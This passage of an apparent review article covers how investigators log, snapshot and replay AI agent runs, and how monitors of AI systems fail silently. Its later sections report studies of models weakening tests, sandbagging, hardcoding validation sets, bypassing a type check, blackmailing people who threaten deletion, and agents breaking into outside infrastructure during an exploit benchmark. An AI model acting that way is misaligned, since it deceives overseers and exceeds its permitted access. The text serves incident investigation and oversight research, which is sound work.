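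Any verdict also depends on the standard the reader applies. A run that completes every part of its task but violates a privacy policy would score highly on a count of completed subtasks and fail a policy check.

The survey mostly classifies methods and doesn't test them against each other. It also repeats some descriptions without checking them. For example, it describes AgentTrace as recording arguments and return values, but the procedure in the AgentTrace paper saves only summaries of them. The survey's comparison of the tools supports its warnings about missing evidence well, but it can't show how often these gaps lead investigators to wrong conclusions.

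### An observer that failed silently

A monitoring system can also stop working without anyone noticing. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) documents ten such failures in one automated observer. Wu runs an agent system that writes digests and analyses for its user, and built the observer to catch cases where the system turns an internal error into fluent but false text. In one earlier case, the system had turned an error page into an analysis of a "platform crisis" that never happened. The observer reads the finished texts, not the agents' action logs, but action logs can have many of the same faults.

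The observer first applies five simple rules to detect warning signs, such as error codes in the middle of an article. If the text triggers a rule, a language model then examines the text and must support any accusation with an exact quotation. The program discards quotations that it can't find in the text.

Wu tested the rules on past incidents. They caught all six known examples of false text and flagged none of four sound texts, but they missed all four examples of a kind that had no rule. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left no sign in any text that the observer could read, so better rules would not have helped with those.

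The live test was largely inconclusive. Wu wrote down the rules for judging the results before looking at them. The observer ran for 26 days without affecting anything, then for 12 recorded days in which its verdicts counted. It raised no alarms in either period. Wu does not claim perfect accuracy from this, because the observer would have raised no alarms whether there was nothing to find or it was unable to find anything. A simple count on 5 October showed another 56 daily entries without an alarm.

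The observer's own faults are the more useful result. For five days it scanned three disabled jobs while its daily runs reported success. Its tests wrote invented failures into the real history for about two months. It flagged a complete article as cut off because its sample of the article ended mid-word. On the first day its verdicts were supposed to count, it added them after the system had prepared the scoring, so the report wrongly listed them as affecting the score. Another fault would have made it report success on a day when it had failed to save its report. Wu found some of these faults before they did any damage. People found all of them by reading the observer's output sceptically, auditing its code or checking a switch before relying on it, rather than through its ordinary operation.

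Later audits found similar faults in other checks on the same system. A program that verified the hash chain of a tamper-evident audit log reported no problem when the entire log was missing. A scan for leaked secrets gave the same reassuring message whether it had found nothing or had been unable to run. An alert for a complete loss of the language model searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written, but it had passed its test because the test supplied the phrase.

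Wu's remedy for weak rules is to switch off each one and confirm that the example it normally catches now gets through. Operators could test logs in a similar way by having an agent run a harmless, known command every day and raising an alarm if the command is missing from any log that should contain it. This would reveal a log that has stopped recording, but not one that leaves out only certain events.

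The study covers one system on one computer, and the observer stopped whenever the computer was off. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, built the observer, labelled the past incidents and wrote the paper, so no independent person checked the labels. Improvements to the system may also have left the observer with less to catch. The ten failures show that a careful developer who expected silent failures and was looking for them still produced several, but because of these limits they can't establish a failure rate for monitors in general.

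### Volume and cost

It is safer to filter log entries when reading them than when recording them. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that if an early filter discards the decisive entry, no later step can recover it. The common objection to recording everything, that important entries will get lost among trivial ones, is mainly about reading the log. Even AgentSight's short demonstration of a single attack produced 521 events, but its merged list of 37 is much easier to review, and an operator can keep the other records in case the merging hid something.

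Storage is a more serious constraint, although much of the volume is avoidable when a harness resends the history with every request, as Codex does. Suppose that each step adds 5 kilobytes and a run has 200 steps. Saving the whole prompt every time takes

5 × (1 + 2 + ... + 200) = 5 × 200 × 201 / 2 = 100,500 kilobytes

or about 100 megabytes. Saving only the new text at each step takes 200 × 5 = 1,000 kilobytes, or 1 megabyte, and an investigator can rebuild any prompt by joining the pieces in order. For 10,000 runs a day, this is the difference between about a terabyte and 10 gigabytes. The log must also note every occasion when the harness shortens the history, or the rebuilt prompts will be wrong from that point on. A fingerprint of each full prompt would let the investigator check them.

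Sampling is a riskier way to save space. An operator can estimate a service's average speed from 1 per cent of its records. But if one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, an operator who keeps only that 1 per cent has a 99 per cent chance of discarding the only record of it. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that a program should supply at the start of a span to help decide whether to keep it. These include the operation and the model but can't include the outcome, because it isn't known yet. An operator who decides at the end of the run can take alarms into account, but may still discard a run that caused harm without setting one off.

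Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, examined Agentverse, a platform for hosting agents, in early 2026. Agentverse deleted log entries once they fell outside a rolling window, and it offered no search. It also could not stream entries elsewhere, so an operator who wanted a lasting record had to keep fetching them. Without those copies, anyone who learned of an incident after the window had passed would have found no logs of it.

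Reading the logs costs money too, especially if a language model does it. Wu kept this cost down by calling the model only when one of the simple rules was triggered, so the 12 quiet days required no calls. But the model never examines anything the rules miss, and the rules missed all four unfamiliar examples.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues question whether more data is always better, since every extra field takes up storage and exposes more private information. As future work, they propose experiments that remove one kind of record at a time and test which conclusions still hold. Operators could use the results to decide which fields they can safely drop for a given purpose. Wang and colleagues also suggest recording in more detail once something looks suspicious. This saves storage but leaves a less detailed record of the steps that led up to the suspicion. Operators could preserve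 those steps by keeping full records for a few weeks and then deleting those that nobody has flagged, provided that someone notices the incident before the records are deleted.

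## Tests of snapshots, resets and replay

To reconstruct what an agent did, an investigator needs a saved starting point as well as a log. Developers had other reasons to build tools that save an environment's state. Some agents try one approach to a problem, go back and try another, and companies train agents by running the same task many times from the same state. Both uses require copying and restoring environments quickly. Most published measurements come from this work, so they cover ordinary mistakes and provide little evidence about agents that try to get around the tools.

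### What each method saves

Suppose an agent is repairing an online shop's inventory program. It has edited two source files, installed a package and filled a database on the container's disk. It has also started a web server, which holds 30 unsaved orders in memory and has an open connection to an outside payment service.

If a written specification names a package without a version number, a later rebuild may install a newer version. A versioned image prevents this by storing the installed files. Each image has a digest, a fingerprint of its contents, so two people can check that they are starting from the same files.

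In a layered file system, the image stays unchanged at the bottom and the agent's changes go into a writable layer on top. To take a snapshot, the sandbox freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it. To restore the snapshot, it drops every layer added since. This recovers the source files, the package and the database, but not the web server or the orders in its memory.

Saving the contents of memory requires a process checkpoint or a virtual-machine snapshot. CRIU, a Linux tool for process checkpoints, writes the memory and open files of running programs to disk. A virtual-machine snapshot saves the state of an entire simulated computer. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a snapshot that stores the disk's state in one file and the state of the processor, memory and devices in another.

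| Method | Source files | Package and database | Web server and unsaved orders | Payment connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild from a specification or image | original version | no | no | no |
| Git, which tracks versions of source code | yes | no | no | no |
| Layered file system | yes | yes | no | no |
| Process checkpoint plus file snapshot | yes | yes | yes | needs reconnecting |
| Virtual-machine snapshot, including the disk | yes | yes | yes | needs reconnecting |

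The saved memory and files have to come from the same moment. If an operator restores only the files, the web server will keep using data from files that no longer exist. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that avoids this problem by banning background processes. Nothing the agent started is still running at the end of a turn, so a copy of the disk is enough. The ban would rule out the web server in the example.

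Restored network connections fail because the state of the computer at the other end has changed since the snapshot. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) closes these connections during the restore so that programs can open new ones. *OS-Wizard* (2026) could not reliably restore the state of one virtual graphics device and ran its machines without that device. A login token in the saved memory may also have expired by the time anyone restores the snapshot. A snapshot of the sandbox does not include records kept by outside services, such as a payment service.

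Saving the complete state is easier in a simulator than on an ordinary computer. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) lists what its snapshots of a physics simulator contain, including positions, velocities, the simulated time and the state of the random-number generator. Nobody can write such a complete list for an ordinary computer. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* compares the agent's observations and task score before and after a restore, but cautions that these checks can't prove the two states are equivalent.

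### Speed and storage

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed comparison in *DeltaBox*. They built a sandbox of that name and tested it against five alternatives. The workload came from agents repairing real software bugs with a search program that often returned to earlier states. A typical run had about 26 snapshots and 28 restores. The researchers replayed the same kind of recorded run on each system and measured the average time per operation.

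| System | Save (milliseconds) | Restore (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then repeat every earlier command | 313 | 14,221 |
| Firecracker virtual machine, saving only changes | 648 | 2,568 |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 | 610 |
| CubeSandbox (virtual machine) | 840 | 644 |
| E2B (virtual machine) | 1,072 | 425 |
| DeltaBox | 11 | 2 |

DeltaBox takes a snapshot of the agent's memory by making a frozen copy of its process. The copy shares memory with the original until one of them changes something. DeltaBox makes the copy while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, so the agent loses no time. To restore the snapshot, it starts a new process from the frozen copy. If it has discarded that copy to free up memory, it restores from disk in about 9 milliseconds.

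The time saved matters when a search program restores dozens of times in one run. With DeltaBox, the runs took 1 to 2 per cent longer than the model calls and actions alone, compared with 64 to 86 per cent longer with E2B. But an operator who restores a container after an alarm will hardly notice the difference between 2 milliseconds and half a second.

DeltaBox is also a weaker choice for containment. Several attempts at a task can share one virtual machine, and the rollback doesn't cover the machine's kernel or files outside the folder that holds the task's code. If an agent wrote a file outside that folder, it could still find the file there after the rollback. E2B and CubeSandbox restore the whole machine, which is slower but leaves less behind.

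Saving only what has changed reduces storage. Dong and colleagues found that a step changed 12.2 per cent of the process memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files on average. For a process with 1 gigabyte of memory and a run of 200 steps, saving all of the memory every time would take 200 gigabytes. Saving it once and then only the changes would take

1 + 199 × 0.122 = 25.3 gigabytes

Each snapshot depends on earlier ones, so restoring takes longer as the chain grows, and an operator who deletes an old one to save space can make every later snapshot useless. DeltaBox can skip the snapshot after commands that only read files, and rerun those commands during a restore. Read-only commands made up 77 per cent of the steps in one test.

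Memory limits how many environments can run at once. *BunshinRL* (2026) reports that a full batch of browser environments saved with CRIU did not fit in a server's 256 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to run fewer at a time. Each small virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel, and its programs have to wait for a turn on the virtual processor and then for the virtual processor's turn on the real one.

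### Whether a rollback recovers from a failure

Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, borrows from databases the idea of a transaction, an operation that either takes full effect or has no effect. The prototype blocks commands that are on a list of destructive commands and lets harmless ones through. Before any other command, it copies the project folder, and it restores that copy if the command ends with an error. In the tests, the prototype blocked all 20 forbidden commands and rolled back all 20 failures.

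Yan reports a time overhead of 14.5 per cent, but the timings in the paper suggest it is higher. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39 per cent. Most of the extra time was spent copying a 250-megabyte folder, which a layered file system would largely avoid.

A more serious weakness is that the prototype recognises a failure only when a command returns an error. If the agent deletes the wrong folder with a command that isn't on the list, the deletion succeeds without an error, so the prototype accepts the change and discards the snapshot. The perfect score therefore applies only to failures that produce an error. To protect against other mistakes, an operator has to keep snapshots at least until someone or something has checked the result.

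In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) tested whether a new agent does better by continuing from a snapshot of a failed attempt or by starting again. They ran each method five times on each of five programming tasks, with the same total token budget for both methods. Starting again succeeded in 17 of 25 runs, and continuing from a snapshot succeeded in 6. Snapshots preserved wrong edits along with useful work, and new agents tended to build on the wrong edits. The new agents also used much of their budget working out what the previous agent had been doing.

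The result changed when the progress was stored in a database that Git did not track. An agent that started from a full snapshot solved the task in four of five attempts. It never solved the task when it started with only the source-code changes or from a clean state. In the one failure from a full snapshot, the database was intact, but the agent declared the task finished without making the last required change.

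Graviet works for Daytona, which sells the sandboxes used in the tests. The first result is more convincing than the database result because it went against the company's product, whereas the researchers designed the database task to need a full snapshot. Both tests were small and used one inexpensive model. The lesson about wrong edits is probably the most useful for recovery after an incident, because the operator has to choose a snapshot from before the first mistake, and a log is usually the only way to identify it.

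### Changes outside the sandbox

An operator can reverse some changes to outside services by making a second change that cancels the first. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this for databases. Suppose an agent raises the price of item 12 from 40 to 45 and then adds item 90. A proxy between the agent and the database saves the old price before letting the update through, and records the new item's number when the agent adds it. To roll back, the proxy undoes the changes in reverse order, deleting item 90 and then setting the price of item 12 back to 40. The proxy blocks any request that it can't reverse.

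Planarian snapshots the container's files and memory at the same point, so that the container and the database stay consistent. Guo and colleagues recorded agents at work and replayed the recordings with and without Planarian. With a snapshot after every request, 50 database tasks took 3 per cent longer. Nine system-administration tasks took 1 per cent longer, compared with 20 per cent for a method that saved the full container each time. Sixteen software-configuration tasks took under 3 per cent longer with Planarian and 59 per cent longer with the full-container method.

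The guarantee applies only if nobody else is using the same data. If a customer buys item 12 at 45 before the rollback, changing the price back does not cancel the sale. The prototype also covers only databases.

Restoring an agent can cause new harm. If an agent pays a supplier and the operator then restores a snapshot from before the payment, the agent has no memory of paying and may pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes keeping a log of irreversible tool calls that a restore doesn't change. When the restored agent asks to make the same payment, a language model compares the request with the log, and the agent receives the old response without paying again. If the recipient is different, the tool blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the run. A language model can get this comparison wrong, so large payments would still need a stricter check. According to *Resume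 Means Resume* (2026), another tool, Crab, also supplies saved responses to stop restored agents from repeating actions.

A reset must not roll back the log, or it would erase the newest entries. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system that keeps its earlier audit entries and its records of outside effects when it restores a checkpoint.

### Resets between evaluation runs

People who test agents need resets to make their results comparable. They usually create a container from the task's image, run the agent, and then remove the container. Dong and colleagues note that SWE-agent and OpenHands, two widely used programs for coding agents, reset only the project's code, using Git, and leave running programs as they were.

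Changes left by one run can affect the next. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 web tasks to study agent failures, and 70 of them required the agent to change something on a website. If one run cancels an order and nobody restores the site, the next agent with the same task will find no order to cancel. Tests can also leave traces, such as temporary files and caches. DeltaBox removes these by taking a snapshot before each test and restoring it once it has the result.

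Copies that run side by side can also interfere with each other. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* gave each copy a separate disk, because shared snapshot data could let a change in one copy alter another. If even one machine failed to restore properly, the system discarded the whole set and started new machines. This is wasteful, but keeping the set would mean comparing agents that may have started from different states.

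Taking a snapshot may itself affect the outcome. Guo and colleagues tested an agent on video games and suspected that snapshots might disturb frame timing, so they took snapshots during play without letting the agent return to them. This agent scored higher than one without snapshots. If a closely monitored rerun differs from an unmonitored original, the monitoring may therefore be part of the reason, at least for tasks that depend on timing.

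Benchmarks also change when their maintainers correct tasks or update data. The test records in *PACE* (2026) therefore list the benchmark's code revision and data revision separately from the container's digest. Scores from different revisions of the same benchmark may not be comparable.

### Why the same prompt can get a different answer

A run can differ even in a perfectly restored environment, because the model may respond differently. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program that runs it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

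In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines reports giving Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It received 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City.

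The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100 + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In the first line, the computer rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the second, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. A model's answer depends on an enormous number of such sums. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a small rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that one.

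A user can send the same prompt twice and get two different answers, which Thinking Machines traces to batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and its routines divide up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. That number changes with demand, so other people's use of the server can change the answer. Another common explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines tested this by repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a processor, and the results were identical.

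The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, a routine that processes 1,000 items can always split them into pieces of 256, with a smaller one at the end, instead of choosing the piece size to suit the current load. With such routines, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The new routines made the server slower. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the routines. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising the routines, so the slowdown may shrink. It is already acceptable for an investigation that reruns a few hundred episodes.

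However, only whoever runs the model can apply the remedy, and a different processor or software version, which customers of a hosted model can't control either, may still change the answers. Some current models don't accept a temperature setting, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). Its researchers did get exact repeats from a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that a fixed seed alone doesn't guarantee exact repeats.

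### Replaying the recording or asking again

An investigator can reproduce the original episode by saving every reply from the model and outside tools, then giving the harness those replies when it runs again.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, tested a recorder of this kind on six recorded failures. Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times in a row. The tool can also replay some saved replies while running new code for the rest, so a developer could check whether a new safeguard would have blocked the agent's recorded action. For all six failures, this check failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected code. But the model calls were simulated, so the results show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work on a long, messy run.

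Asking the model again answers a different question, which is what it tends to do in that situation. One new run is a weak answer. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that 20 new runs all go well is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

so an investigator could easily miss the problem. It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Luan and colleagues collected 536 failures from three systems in which several agents work together on web tasks, using one model at temperature 0. Running the whole task again reproduced the original failure 68 per cent of the time. Replaying the saved replies up to a chosen step and letting the agents continue live from there reproduced it 81 per cent of the time. The share of failures that recurred in all three attempts rose from 41 per cent with full reruns to 52 per cent with replay.

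About a fifth of attempts did not reproduce the failure even with the earlier steps held fixed, so a successful rerun is poor evidence that someone has fixed the problem. The replay tool also depends on the agents' software behaving the same way when it receives the same replies, and on the operator restoring or isolating any outside service that affects the run.

Saved replies are no longer useful once the agent does something new. If the original agent asked the payment service about order 15 and the new one asks about order 16, the record contains no matching reply. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore recommends deciding in advance how to handle unmatched requests. Luan and colleagues' tool stops if it finds an unmatched request while replaying the earlier steps, which is safer than returning the reply to a different request.

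Investigators should also state whether they used saved replies or made new model calls, since both methods are called replay. *PACE* calls a run with new model calls a "non-deterministic replication". *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agents, lists several modes and what each one guarantees. One mode reruns the agent's program with saved replies. The recorder does not guarantee exact repeats from hosted models, because the company behind a model may change it before the same prompt is sent again.

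### What to save for one run

The table applies these requirements to the agent at the online shop. It combines the results of the snapshot tests with the replay records described in *PACE*, *Replayable Financial Agents* and Luan and colleagues' paper.

| What to save | In the example | To replay the recording | To ask the model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The image's digest and a snapshot of the disk, plus memory if any programs are already running | Needed | Needed |
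| Task and instructions | The full prompt and the description of each tool | Needed to check that requests match | Needed |
| Harness | Its version and settings, including how it reads replies and when it stops | Needed | Needed |
| Model | The exact revision, the provider, the settings actually sent and any seed | Useful for identification | Needed |
| Model replies | Every reply in full, with its place in the run | Needed | Needed up to the step where new replies begin |
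| Tool results | Every response, including the package file and the payment service's answers | Needed | Needed, with a rule for new requests |
| Time and chance | Clock readings and random numbers that programs used | Needed | Needed up to the new step |
| Order of events | Which of several parallel calls finished first | Needed | Needed up to the new step |
| Outside effects | A list of payments and emails already sent | Needed to avoid repeating them | Needed to avoid repeating them |
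| End state | A final snapshot, or a fingerprint of each file | Needed to check the result | Useful for comparison |

The operator doesn't control some of these items. A provider may not reveal the exact revision of a hosted model, or may withdraw it later. In either case, the operator can still replay the recording but can't query the same model again. The payment service keeps its own records, so any new run has to use a simulated copy of the service.

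An operator can test the rest by replaying a run soon after it ends, before removing the original container. *PACE* counts a replay as successful only if every field that should stay the same does. If the shop's program reads the clock and nobody saved the reading, the replay will stop or end in a different state. The operator can then add clock readings to the record before a run that matters.

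## Re-running an agent under changed conditions

An investigator who can restore an agent's environment and query the same model can test explanations of what the agent did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work model forensics. The investigator tries to distinguish a mistake, where the agent caused harm without realising it, from misalignment, where the agent knowingly went against the user's intent. Both can produce the same transcript, so the investigator looks for a change in the situation that would affect a confused agent and a defiant one differently.

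### How an investigation proceeds

*Model Incrimination* describes a protocol in which the investigator reads the agent's reasoning to find possible explanations for its behavior, then tests them by editing the prompt or the environment.

The bug-repair agent that weakened the tests to make them pass may have believed the tests were wrong, or it may have been avoiding work. Its reasoning might support both explanations, with one remark that the tests look out of date and another that a proper repair would take hours. If it believed the tests were wrong, it should stop editing them in a re-run where a note in the project says that someone checked them last week. If it was avoiding work, the note should matter less, and the edits should become rarer as the bug gets easier to fix.

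To test whether the note affects the agent's behavior, the investigator runs the agent many times with the note and many times without it, keeping everything else the same, and compares how often it weakens the tests.

In a long run, it may be unclear which step to edit. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests restarting the agent from different points in the transcript. Suppose a run has 64 steps, and the agent nearly always weakens tests when restarted from step 32 but seldom does when restarted from the beginning. Something in the first 32 steps must have caused the change, and restarts from step 16 will narrow it down further. Six rounds of halving are enough to identify a single step. At 50 runs a round, that takes 300 runs, compared with 3,200 for testing every step. Halving works only if one step made most of the difference.

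The method depends heavily on readable reasoning. According to the post, even a monitor that could correctly answer any yes-or-no question about an agent could not replace this reasoning, because the investigator needs it to think of the right questions.

### Why one re-run proves little

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after incidents, cites earlier work that treats the unpredictability of a model's decisions as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. An investigator can still estimate how often an agent does something by running it repeatedly.

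Suppose the bug-repair agent weakens the tests in 30 per cent of runs (an invented figure). The investigator adds an instruction to leave the tests alone and runs the agent once, and it doesn't weaken them. That would happen 70 per cent of the time even if the instruction had no effect, so a single clean run is weak evidence that the instruction worked, and it is weaker still when the behaviour is rarer.

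| How often the unchanged agent weakens the tests | Chance of one clean run if the sentence has no effect | Clean runs in a row needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 70 per cent | 9 |
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 99 per cent | 299 |

The investigator can't tell which row applies without also re-running the unchanged version. People investigate a run because it went wrong, so the incident alone provides almost no evidence of how often the agent behaves that way.

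If the agent weakens the tests in 15 of 50 unchanged runs and 1 of 50 edited ones, the sentence almost certainly made a difference. If the true rate were still 30 per cent, the chance of seeing at most one case in 50 edited runs would be less than one in a million. A result of 15 and 10 could easily be luck. Even the clear result shows only that the sentence matters. The agent may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or it may have understood and cut corners, as it does only when nobody has explicitly forbidden it.

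### Clarifying the instructions

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one of several published cases of this kind. The researcher Singh told Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, to use only one particular tool, which was corrupted. The model broke the instruction, which looked like possible deliberate deception. When the instructions also covered what to do if the tool didn't work, the behaviour disappeared. The model probably broke the original instructions because they left it to choose between obeying and finishing the task. The result doesn't prove that the model was unaware of breaking a rule, but it shows that clearer instructions are enough to fix the problem in that setting.

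The post also describes a study by Hopman and colleagues of models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them. The prompt told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that line cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent, so the line caused most of the blackmail. Something else must explain the remaining 18 per cent, which is still a high rate.

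In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues investigated models that reported wrongdoing, took shortcuts, deceived people about a sabotaged evaluation, or sandbagged, which means deliberately scoring below their ability. In the sandbagging environment, a model solves maths problems and finds documentation about what will happen to its deployment if it scores too well. According to the later post, DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model, often interpreted the documentation in a close variant of this environment as an instruction to underperform, whereas an evaluator who saw a low score might suspect the model of protecting its deployment. The post suggests R1 did this because surprising details usually matter to the task during training, so a model may learn to treat them as hints.

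Singh and colleagues traced one instance of R1's deception to a tendency to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had made up and attributed to it. None of the other models they studied did this. An investigator who edits an agent's history and lets it continue from there may therefore be measuring the agent's tendency to stay consistent with the edited history.

The conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking and the validation set is less convincing. The model's task was to write a prompt that would make GPT-3.5, a much older model, better at maths in general, and it had a set of validation problems to check its progress. Kimi often hardcoded the set, tailoring the prompt to those particular problems, which raises the score without improving GPT-3.5's maths. When the harness made it write after each turn whether it was at risk of hardcoding, it stopped hardcoding. *If we had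 a misalignment warning shot* concludes that the cause was poor judgement. But the model could also infer from the question that somebody objects to hardcoding and may be checking, which would give a deliberate cheater a reason to stop too. One way to test between these explanations would be to make the model write about an unrelated risk after each turn. If it still stopped hardcoding, the pause for reflection would be the more likely cause.

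### Kimi's shortcuts

A second Kimi study goes further by testing several predictions. The model had to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) to a software library and then commit a small file. The library already contained many such errors, so the new check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs, often after remarking that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

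If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should have taken the workaround less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly. If it had misunderstood the task, then when asked about the situation in the third person, it should sometimes have said that the errors should stay, but it never did. Together these results make a misunderstanding unlikely.

The researchers then looked for signs that Kimi knew the user would disapprove. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, knowing that a narrow review would miss the workaround. A model trying to hide its cheating should choose the narrow review more often after it has cheated, but Kimi never showed this pattern. The post concludes that the laziness is real and that there is no substantial evidence of misalignment, though Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been unwilling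 to conceal what it had done.

There are two further reasons for caution. Concealment is a narrower thing than misalignment as the post defines it, since a worker can cut corners openly while knowing that the boss would object. The test also needs many runs. At a 13 per cent workaround rate, 100 runs contain about 13 cases of cheating. If Kimi hid its work in a tenth of those cases, the chance of seeing no concealment at all would be

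0.9¹³ = 0.25

or one in four.

### A behaviour with several causes

*Why Did My Model Do That?* gives its most detailed numbers for an environment in which Kimi K2.5 has to improve a company's email to investors. A legal review in the files reveals that the company's main client uses its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in the email in 65 per cent of runs. Singh and colleagues then changed the files or the recipient.

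| Condition | Runs in which the model disclosed its concerns |
|---|---|
| Original version, sent to investors | 65 per cent |
| Ordinary business content in place of the surveillance | 0 per cent |
| Ethical content removed | 35 per cent |
| Several major factors removed together | about 3 per cent |
| Sent to the company's board | 88 per cent |
| Sent to a reporter | 29 per cent |
| Sent to a regulator | 23 per cent |
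| Sent to landlords | 11 per cent |

The ordinary-content version is a control, showing that the model was reacting to the surveillance rather than to an accident of the set-up. Removing the ethical content had about three times the effect of any other single change to the files, so it was the largest cause. But a model that cared only about ethics should have told the regulator at least as readily as the investors. The rates for different recipients suggest that who stood to lose money also mattered.

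Reading the reasoning alone would have led to a different conclusion, because it contained endorsements of many motives at once, and ethics was not the one mentioned most. DeepSeek v3.2 never disclosed anything in the same environment, so the behaviour depends on the model as well as the files.

### When an edit changes more than intended

Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect by itself, but it lowered the disclosure rate once the researchers had removed several other factors. An investigator who tested only one factor at a time would have concluded that the country did not matter. In one such combination, the change lowered the rate from 18 to 13 per cent, and it takes about 400 runs of each version to distinguish a gap that small from chance.

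*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes environment edits as simple to make but hard to make well, and warns of two more problems. An edit may fail to remove everything it should. For example, deleting the ethical passages from a legal review might leave a client's name that lets the model guess the rest. An edit can also have side effects, as the question about hardcoding probably did.

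No one can look up an agent's true motive, so the researchers rely on several experiments that don't share the same flaw. They also advise against concluding much from a failed prediction, because a badly built experiment is often the more likely explanation. That is sensible, but it could let an investigator count every success for a favoured theory and excuse every failure. A positive control reduces this risk. If the review-scope test catches a model that someone has trained to hide its work, its failure to catch Kimi is stronger evidence that Kimi wasn't hiding its work.

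The post describes a rough attempt at such a control. In one version of a payment task, an agent has a hidden instruction to send money to an address that closely resembles a friend's. In the other, an agent does the task honestly, and the researchers then edit its transcript, replacing the friend's address with the lookalike throughout. Both transcripts show money going to the same address, but a good forensic method should incriminate only the agent with the hidden instruction.

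There is also disagreement about what counts as a motive in a language model. The post concedes that one part of a model might drive an action while another part represents it as wrong, and that blackmail in one setting may be weak evidence of the model's character elsewhere. It responds by defining a motive as a simple factor that helps explain behaviour across many situations. Kimi's laziness fits this definition better than most, because the workaround rate rose with the amount of work. But the definition is about predicting behaviour, so it leaves open whether the model "knew" anything, and the distinction between mistakes and misalignment depends on that.

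### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in real use, so a re-run could make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Gemini models sometimes worked out which bad action a test was designed to detect and took it on purpose. In another study, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its environment as a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or as a simulation without consequences. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated persistently at puzzles even when instructed not to, but most of the cheating disappeared when its opponent was a human. The reassuring interpretation is that it cheats only when nobody gets hurt. If so, its behaviour in a sandbox would be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

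Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that finds a situation artificial from one that works out what the test measures and adjusts to it. In the email experiments, Kimi K2.5 expressed suspicion in fewer than 10 per cent of runs. It behaved almost identically in those runs and the others, and the researchers left the suspicious runs out of the main analysis anyway. This is good evidence that expressed suspicion made little difference in these experiments, though it can't rule out suspicion that the model never wrote down.

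Re-running a real incident has an advantage over an invented test, because a faithful copy should lead the agent to believe the same things about its situation as it did the first time. The advantage shrinks with each difference between the copy and the original, such as a simulated website that gives odd replies or an added instruction that looks planted. A newer model may also recognise a famous incident from its training data.

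### OpenAI's tests after July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later tested whether those safeguards would have made a difference. The results in its August report are the company's own and largely preliminary.

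For one counterfactual re-run, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. It compared the simple system prompts used for research models with a production harness and its system prompt. According to one passage of the report, the rate fell by more than 100 times with the ChatGPT harness. According to another, it fell to less than 1 per cent of the baseline with the Codex harness. The figures agree, but ChatGPT and Codex are different products, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ran two tests or described one inconsistently.

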